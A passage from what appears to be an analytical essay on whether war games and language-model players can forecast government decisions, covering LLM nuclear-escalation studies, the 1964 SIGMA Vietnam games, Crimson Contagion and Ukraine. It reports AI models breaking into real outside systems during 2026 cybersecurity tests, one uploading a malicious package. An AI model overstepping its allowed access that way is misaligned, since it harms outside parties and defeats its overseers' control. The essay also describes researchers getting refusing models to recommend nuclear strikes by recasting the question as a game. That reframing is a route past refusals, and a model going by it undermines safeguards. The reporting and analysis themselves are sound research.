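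In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison between language models and human players. They recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and asked them to advise a US president during a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. An American carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia vessels, and teams recommended when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, teams learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with a single model writing the discussion and decisions of a whole team.

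The researchers compared how often models and experts chose each of the 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to let the AI weapon select targets more often than the experts did, but all three models also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon.

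The models did better at reproducing what changed the experts' decisions. The researchers had randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China sought to escalate. Only China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. The result partly supports using models to compare versions of a game, but the test was fairly easy because a player could pass it by reacting to a hostile China and ignoring the technical details.

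The models were poor at playing particular people. Their simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the decision. When Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", the team's moves did not change significantly. A researcher therefore could not have used these models to find out how a cautious president and a reckless one would differ.

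### Nuclear use and the goal in the prompt

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military use, in 20 of Payne's 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. By comparison, players used nuclear weapons in two of Pauly's 26 archived games, though the crises were different. Payne's models never chose any of the eight concession options in roughly 650 decisions.

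Some of the escalation came from the game's rules, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents and unauthorised actions. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were such accidents. The 95% figure may also include accidents, although the models often discussed tactical nuclear weapons as a legitimate way to pressure an opponent.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. Payne scored actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

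The wording of a scenario could also push a model towards force. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as an instruction to press its advantage. Payne counts such reasoning as support for the theory that rising powers act before their opportunity passes. But the idea was already in the prompt, so the model's repetition of it is weak evidence for the theory.

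League and Dawson's AI players behaved very differently at first. Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, set their own aims and could propose any move. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

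League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause the escalation, rather than anything in the models. Their evidence is weak because they played each version only a few times and do not name the models. If they played each version three times, for example, and all three games with the new objective went nuclear while none of the earlier three did, chance alone would produce a split that complete about one time in ten. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered.

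Even so, the disagreement is a good reason not to quote 95% as the rate at which AI models use nuclear weapons, because the rate depends on the game as well as the model. Each of Payne's games ended with a winner, so a model that made a major concession might lose. A real government can accept a bad settlement and still regard it as a success because it kept its cities from being destroyed.

The same problem would affect an AGI game. If the designer instructs the American player to "prevent China from gaining a decisive lead", the designer has already largely decided whether the United States will choose sabotage. In *Two Moonshots*, people disagreed about whether preventing a Chinese lead should be the priority at all. Giving a model that priority as an instruction removes an argument that might decide what a real cabinet does.

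League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. Players would either set their own goals or be given them, and would either choose moves from a menu or write their own. Testing all four combinations would separate the effect of assigned goals from the effect of menus, but the results would still describe the behaviour of a model rather than a cabinet.

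Researchers sometimes have to disguise a question before a language model will answer it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. In that game only one country has nuclear weapons, its opponent cannot retaliate, and a launch wins. The models' choices may therefore reflect only how they play a board game, and the refusals do not show what a president would do either.

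### An unusually calm Russia

Models can also be too restrained. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which a model, identified in the report as ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, representing about a day, the model combined coast guard vessels, an oil export ban, staged media footage and covert underwater operations.

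The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised many of these tactics. But the model never made a nuclear threat, and some experts thought it more logical and measured than the Kremlin. Wolfe says this is likely because the prompt penalised escalation and because models trained on large amounts of text tend towards rational, consensus answers. Payne's models were also trained on large amounts of text, yet they used nuclear weapons in almost every game, so such training does not make a model cautious in every setting.

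No human team played Russia, so the game could not test whether people would have done better. Judges may also find a move plausible because it matches what they already expect of Russia. The game shows that a model can produce credible Russian moves, but not how often Russia would make them.

### Whether better models would be better substitutes

Newer models will probably hold more realistic discussions and keep track of long games more reliably. That would fix only part of the problem, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which distinguishes two reasons why a model may not behave like a person. The model may be bad at finding the strategic move, which better models or prompts can correct. Or it may find the strategic move while people do something else. Making the model better at strategy will not correct the second error and could make it worse.

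Fear, pride and exhaustion could all lead a cabinet to reject the move it would choose by calculation alone. Payne suggests that his models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also suggests that people's restraint since 1945 may be more fragile than it looks and may never have faced enough pressure to break. We cannot tell from his games which explanation is right, because no human teams played the same scenarios.

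Training data is another likely source of error. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express many of their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

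There is no historical record of an AGI crisis for models to learn from, so they may draw instead on forecasts, published war games and stories such as *AI 2027*. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. A model could similarly have Washington and Beijing race for AGI because that is what happens in familiar stories.

### Checking a design and finding neglected moves

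Panda and Reddie think games played only by models are informative about models but not about human decisions in a crisis. They still see several uses for models in games with human players, none of which requires the model to act as a government would. A model can check a scenario for contradictions before anyone plays it, prepare answers to questions players might ask, or help players think through an adversary's response.

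RAND could have models play *Robot Insurgency* 500 times before inviting any officials. If every run produced the same course of action, the designers could check whether the briefing made the alternatives look foolish. If the outputs often included requests for a fact that the briefing left out, human players might ask for it too. The designers would then fix the scenario and discard the tally of the models' moves.

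Models could also find moves that the designers had overlooked. A move that a model makes in 1% of its runs will almost certainly appear at least once in 500 runs. People who know the government would still have to judge whether such a move was realistic.

In Wolfe's game, the model invented a legal justification for Russia's presence near Svalbard. The attachés then had to debate how to challenge a claim that was baseless but plausible enough to complicate their public message. Allied governments could prepare for such a tactic even if they doubted that Russia would use it. Running the game more times will not reveal moves that the model never comes up with, so adding different models is more useful for finding those.

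Models can also replace some adjudicators. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to describe the consequences of the countries' actions, while fixed rules changed measures such as military strength. War Room (2026) reports that a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in a teaching game. A model adjudicator might be more consistent than several human facilitators, but it could also repeat the same bad ruling in every run. Designers could have experts review a sample of model and human rulings without telling them which came from a model.

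### Governments that take advice from AI

If a government consulted a language model in a crisis, that model's choices would be direct evidence about how that government would act. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Defense Department was testing five language models for military planning in a simulated conflict. Officials who rely on such a model may come to follow its recommendations with little thought, even if they keep the formal power to decide.

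That formal power still matters. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that a US defence law for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. These commitments don't stop a leader from asking a model for advice, and they don't cover a cyberattack on a data centre.

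To estimate the effect of such advice, researchers need to know how often officials follow it. Suppose a cabinet would order sabotage 30% of the time if its AI adviser recommended it and 10% of the time otherwise. If the adviser recommends sabotage in 20% of crises, the cabinet orders it in 14% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%). If a new version of the model recommends it in 80% of crises, an increase of 60 percentage points, the cabinet's rate rises by 12 points, to 26%.

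Games with only AI players could measure how often the AI adviser recommends sabotage, as long as researchers use the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same kind of briefing that the government uses. To measure how officials respond to the advice, researchers would need games with human players in which a randomly chosen half of the groups receive it. League and Dawson want war games to study this combination of people and AI, since the decision depends on both the quality of the advice and people's willingness to follow it.

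A government could use the same games to stress-test a model before adopting it as an adviser. Payne's results suggest that testers should vary the deadline, because someone who saw only GPT-5.2's open-ended games might have judged it reliably cautious. League and Dawson's results suggest that testers should also vary the objective, so that officials learn before a crisis whether adding the words "on our terms" stops a model from advising negotiation.

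Testers should also give the adviser false information. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) cites a September 2026 CNN story, based on unnamed sources, about a "close call" after the US military used AI for a false intelligence report. A model that gives sensible advice when the briefing is accurate could still help start a conflict if it treats a false report as true. In an AGI crisis, the false report might be about how close a rival is to superintelligence, and officials might have no quick way to check it.

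## Game moves compared with what governments later did

Using war games as forecasts requires knowing how often they have matched real decisions, and hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, came closest, but most of his cases were disputes about pay or business.

### Green's experiments

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. He used six real conflicts, four of them from earlier work by the forecasting expert Scott Armstrong. Participants received a neutral description of a conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions.

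Some participants picked the decision they thought most likely, which Green calls unaided judgement. Game theorists, who analyse strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. In the role-plays, each participant took one part, such as a union negotiator or a mediator, and dealt with the people playing the other parts until the group reached a decision, which was taken as its forecast. Groups that ran out of time recorded what they thought they would have decided.

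The role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for unaided judgement and an expected 27% for picking at random. One of the six cases involved no interaction between opposing sides, and Armstrong's commentary *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) reanalysed the results without it. Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) also left it out and added three new conflicts, chosen to resemble the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast.

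| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
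| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play forecasts were the most accurate in every conflict. The 77 academics, students and practitioners whom Green and Armstrong surveyed beforehand expected otherwise. Their median guesses were 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

The results look even better if we take the most common role-play outcome in each conflict as a single forecast. That forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. But with only eight conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of such combined forecasts runs from about 47% to nearly 100%.

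In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who used structured analogies, a method of forecasting from the outcomes of similar past conflicts, were right 45% of the time. Role-play was therefore more accurate than experts, whether they were asked for a quick forecast or used this more careful method.

Green's explanation is that role-play is more realistic. An observer has to imagine how the union will respond to management's response to the union, and soon loses track, whereas role-players only have to react to what the other side has just done. This fits Schelling's argument for separate teams and is a reason to prefer games like *Intelligence Rising* to RAND's single committee.

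However, the case that Green later dropped is the one most like RAND's format. Participants played the board of a drug company in a conflict over one of its products, and nobody played the consumers or the regulator. The participants made the same decision as the real board 76% of the time, while unaided judges predicted it 34% of the time and game theorists 84%. A single committee can evidently be informative when its members share a clear interest, as a company's directors do, but the members of a cabinet facing an AGI crisis may not agree on what the national interest is.

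### How far the experiments reach

Only one of these conflicts was between governments. In 1975 Syria filled a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries moved troops to the border. Nine of the ten role-play groups and six of the eight game theorists chose the right outcome, that Syria would release more water, so the role-players had only a slight advantage. When Green later asked five people to rate how well each option described the real outcome, most thought that none matched it completely.

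The list of options is a bigger problem when applying the results to AGI. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was written after the conflict ended, by someone who knew what had happened and would normally have included it. The players only had to pick the right option from a handful, whereas a government in an AGI crisis might do something nobody had listed. Green acknowledges this and wants more tests on conflicts that are still unresolved.

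All the conflicts were also in the past, and most had to be disguised so that participants would not recognise them. The disguises removed most of what real forecasters know about the people involved. A forecaster who knew the Syrian leader's record might have done better than the students who judged the case without role-playing it.

Most role-players were students too, but Green also recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, to play the nurses' dispute in two groups. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, while the student groups typically finished within an hour. When asked what would have happened if they had continued, both experienced groups named the real settlement. Two groups are too few to establish a difference, but students may have settled quickly because they had less practice at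 holding out.

Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the design was biased towards the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger than measured. He was not a neutral judge, because he had supplied much of the role-play data. Still, Green's experiments are the best evidence that people acting out a conflict can anticipate real decisions better than people thinking about it. They support using role-play to forecast bargaining between a few parties over a known set of outcomes.

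A game's results can be ignored even when they prove accurate. Green describes a role-play at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, in which executives played the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. The executives ignored the results because the behaviour in the role-play was so different from what they expected. One manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future". The US government had a similar experience with its games about Vietnam.

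### The SIGMA games and Vietnam

In early 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the United States could save South Vietnam by bombing the North. He reasoned that Hanoi would call off the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, to protect the industry it had built up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tested the idea in a war game, SIGMA I-64, played from 6 to 9 April. The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists three teams of about 15 people and two moves, with the control team judging the outcomes.

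Harold Ford, an intelligence officer who took part in the game, later wrote in a history published by the CIA that the American team bombed North Vietnam and the North responded by sending more troops south. By the end, the United States could either greatly expand the war and risk Chinese intervention, or back down and lose prestige. In September the Joint Chiefs ran SIGMA II with far more senior players, including McGeorge Bundy, General Earle Wheeler and the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, but it also ended in stalemate.

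President Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965 and sent Marines ashore the same month. The games' results can be compared with what followed.

| Question | In the 1964 games | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Would bombing make Hanoi give in? | No, it sent more troops south | No, it sent more troops south |
| Would American ground troops go in? | Yes | Yes, from March 1965 |
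| Would the president mobilise the country? | The American team in SIGMA II called for partial mobilisation | Johnson did not call up the reserves in 1965 |
| Would the United States fight China? | By the end of SIGMA II the American team was preparing to bomb Chinese targets | China sent support troops to North Vietnam, but the two countries did not go to war |

The first row is a success, but the games did better than only one of three groups of experts. Americans playing the North Vietnamese anticipated how a foreign government would respond to a policy that had not yet begun. A dozen officials from several agencies, led by Robert Johnson of the State Department, had reached the same conclusion by ordinary analysis on 1 March, five weeks before SIGMA I. A formal intelligence estimate that October predicted that Hanoi would probably suspend its attacks for a while if the bombing increased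 gradually. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and was right.

The second row is less impressive because the designers had set up the games to explore American escalation. The American team's opening moves in SIGMA II also closely followed plans the government had already drafted, so they were not an independent prediction that the government would adopt those plans.

In the other two rows, the games did not match what leaders later chose to do. The players escalated further and faster than Johnson, who preferred to fight without putting the country on a war footing and took care to keep China out. Fear of China was reasonable after the Korean War, but it made the games more pessimistic on that point than what actually happened.

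### Remembering the hits

The Marine landing in SIGMA II probably came from the scenario writers, so it tells us little about how players behave. People who retell the story often mention the dates. In Ford's account for the CIA, the officer playing the president sent a Marine force to Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar, ten days before the real Marines landed on 8 March. But play opened on 12 April in that calendar, and the landing was part of the events leading up to the opening.

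A close match between an event's date in a scenario and its real date is also less surprising than it looks. Suppose a scenario contains 20 dated events, each with a 5% chance of happening within two weeks of its date. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Years later, people are likely to write about the match and forget the other events.

Forecasts reconstructed from memory after the war are also weak evidence. The Hoover Institution (2024), in an account of a panel on the games, says they indicated that the war might need as many as 500,000 troops, about the number the United States had in Vietnam by the end of 1967. William Sullivan, an American diplomat, recalled in his memoirs that a game in 1963 had ended with 500,000 troops stuck in Vietnam and riots against the draft at home. But the organisers appear to have cancelled the 1963 game before anyone played it, so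 Sullivan was probably thinking of another game in the series.

The same game can be counted as both a successful and a failed prediction. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) credits the SIGMA series with stressing how much public opinion would matter, and quotes the SIGMA I-64 report on the need for strong public support. Ford and another CIA officer who had played in that game complained a week afterwards that it had seriously underestimated public, congressional and world opinion. Without a list of predictions fixed in advance, a reader can pick whichever account suits their argument.

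Sources also disagree about basic facts. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, describes a game in late summer 1964 as part of Robert Johnson's study, but Ford says the study was finished before either game took place. Kempster adds that the president probably read the study's results, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the games' results got past Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson.

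Schneider, who studies how games influence foreign policy, told the panel at the Hoover Institution that a game should not be judged by whether it predicted the future. That is fair to designers who had other aims. But anyone who cites SIGMA as a reason to trust the AGI games is treating it as a record of forecasts, and so has to count the forecasts it got wrong as well.

### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

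From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a new influenza virus that starts in China and reaches the United States with air travellers. Federal agencies, 12 states, hospitals and local health departments took part. The New York Times described the exercises in March 2020 in *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. In the scenario, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

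Many of the participants were playing themselves. A state health official had to request masks from the same federal agencies, and under the same rules, as she would in a real pandemic. This is different from a RAND analyst playing the Treasury secretary, and it probably explains why the exercise was so good at revealing institutional failures.

In the game, federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge. State officials and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was available, American manufacturers could not make enough of it, and cities and states made their own separate decisions about closing schools. All of this happened in reality within months. In early 2020, leadership of the federal response passed from the health secretary to the vice president, and the disaster agency FEMA then took over much of the work. States bid against one another for masks and ventilators.

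The exercise gave much less warning of what else happened. In February 2020 the government's test kits turned out to be faulty, so officials could not tell how far the virus had spread. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March that he had wanted to play the danger down. Much of the country then closed for weeks or months, and companies produced vaccines in under a year, faster than most experts had thought possible.

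The game's death toll should not count as a correct prediction, because the designers chose the virus and its severity, and players had no influence on the figure. The official American toll from COVID-19, a different disease, passed 586,000 in May 2021 and later exceeded a million.

The institutional findings were also fairly easy to get right, because disaster exercises commonly reveal confusion over who is in charge. They are still useful, because a gap that exists today will probably still exist in a crisis next year unless somebody closes it, and finding it doesn't require guessing what the president will do. But a reader who counts Crimson Contagion as a successful prediction should also count exercises whose scenarios haven't happened, such as Dark Winter, in which former senior officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States in June 2001.

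### Ukraine before the invasion

In late 2021, when American intelligence reported that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, the White House set up a "Tiger Team" to plan the response. The Washington Post reported on 14 February 2022, ten days before the invasion, that the team had written a playbook for the first days and weeks of a war and had held two tabletop exercises lasting several hours, one of them with cabinet-level officials.

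This is the closest thing in the public record to a real cabinet rehearsing its decisions shortly before it had to make them. Outsiders cannot check the exercises against what the government later did, because they don't have the players' moves. Even a perfect match would not show that games can predict governments in general, because officials who rehearse a package of sanctions, write it down and then impose it are carrying out a plan.

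The exercises took the invasion as their starting point, so the credit for predicting it belongs to intelligence agencies. What followed surprised many of the same experts. American officials feared that Kyiv could fall within days, but President Zelensky stayed in the capital, the Ukrainian army held, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from around the city. A game can easily miss a choice like Zelensky's, because the person playing him risks nothing by staying.

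A second case concerns the fighting. *The Wargame Before the War*, by James Lacey and two co-authors, describes a game that Marine Corps University played shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The article appeared in War on the Rocks on 2 March 2022, when the war was a week old, and reports that the opening of the real campaign was strikingly similar to the game. Military planners can learn something from this, since roads, rivers and troop positions limit what an army can do. But the game offers little evidence about whether Vladimir Putin would attack, because it assumed that he would.

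The article also appeared after the outcome had begun to emerge. A team whose game had ended with Russian troops in central Kyiv would have had less reason to publish that week. To know how well such games predict events, we would need the results of every one played that winter, including the classified ones.

### Why governments depart from the moves

In these cases the games did best on material limits and existing institutional weaknesses, and worst on what particular leaders would choose. This is partly because a game reduces a government to a few people at a table. Suppose 60% of committees in an AGI game recommend sabotage. If a real president would follow that advice half the time, would order sabotage 10% of the time when the committee did not recommend it, and could get the order carried out 70% of the time, sabotage would happen in (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) × 0.7, or about 24% of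 crises.

A president's temperament affects which advice they receive. Ford, in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, cites David Halberstam's account that Johnson saw less and less of the advisers who had doubts. In a war game, by contrast, every player takes part until the end. Agencies also filter advice. Rostow told the secretary of state that bombing could make Hanoi call off the war, although the study group examining his idea was about to report the opposite. Ford found no sign that Rostow ever passed on the group's conclusion.

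SIGMA's critics had their own reasons to dismiss the results. At the end of SIGMA I, LeMay angrily said that somebody had rigged the game. He believed in air power, and his service would have led the bombing. His complaint may also have had some merit, because the control team decided how much damage the bombs did. Any official who dislikes the outcome of an AGI game can make the same complaint about the facilitator.

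President Johnson was running for election in 1964 against Barry Goldwater, whom he called the war candidate. He did not want to start a war before the vote or to look soft on communism. Ford adds that senior officials cared more about America's standing in the world than about Vietnam itself. The games could show that bombing would fail without showing that it was the wrong choice for people who thought withdrawal would be worse. According to Kempster, Robert Johnson similarly concluded that policymakers felt they had no alternative because they expected a negotiated settlement to end in an early communist takeover.

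Law can delay a government's move or change its form, but a player in a war game can order an air strike without considering whether Congress would support it. In June 1964 the CIA's general counsel warned that the administration would face a serious domestic problem if it took more militant steps without specific approval from Congress. The administration already had a draft resolution, and Congress passed it in August after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin.

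The Tonkin episode also shows that players can lack secret information that a president has. CIA director John McCone told Johnson that the North Vietnamese were responding defensively to covert raids on their islands. Someone playing the same crisis without knowing about the raids would think the attack was unprovoked and might recommend a much harsher reply. AGI games have the same weakness if a president knows of a secret operation against a rival's laboratories and the players do not.

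Allies can expand or limit what a government can do. In February 2022 the United States could not have frozen most of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves alone, because much of the money was in Europe. An American committee playing by itself might assume that allies would go along, or assume that they would refuse and drop the measure. Cutting off a rival's supply of AI chips would similarly depend on the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies make the chips or the machines that produce them.

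A timed exercise most clearly removes the choice to wait. On 1 November 1964 the Viet Cong attacked an American airfield near Saigon, destroying five bombers and killing four Americans. The Joint Chiefs urged immediate strikes on the North. Johnson, two days from the election, appointed a working group, and four months later he began the bombing campaign. A game with a one-hour turn would have forced him to approve or reject the strikes, and either answer would have only partly matched what he did.

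Waiting can also change the decision. If each week brings a 10% chance that new evidence will remove the case for an attack, the case has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of surviving eight weeks. But delay can also make force more likely. Johnson's working group was told to recommend how to expand the war, and by the time it reported, whether to expand it was largely no longer in question. In a fast takeoff, a government might not have eight weeks to decide. A two-hour exercise would then be more realistic for an AGI crisis than it would have been for Vietnam.

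### The AI incidents of 2026

RAND set *Robot Insurgency* in late 2025 to early 2026, but no large attack by AI agents occurred in those months. Real AI systems did gain unauthorized access later in 2026, with far milder results than in the game.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempts at concealment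 in the four cases.

One visible US government response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

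The investigation began in the summer, and the first of the four disclosures came at the end of July, so the incidents may not have prompted it. Other parts of the government may also have responded in secret. Still, the FTC has no seat on the Principals Committee that RAND's players portray. It is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices, which players choosing between network shutdowns and military options might never think of. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. A consumer protection agency could therefore affect how companies build advanced AI without any decision by the president's security advisers.

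None of this tests *Robot Insurgency*. RAND did not predict that the attack in the game would happen, and we can learn little from a few intrusions during tests about what the government would do if people were dying in Los Angeles. The most urgent problem in the game was finding out who was behind the attack. That problem did not arise in the same way here, because the company itself named its models as the source. The government had to find out what the companies had known and whether they had misled their customers, which required lawyers with the power to demand documents.
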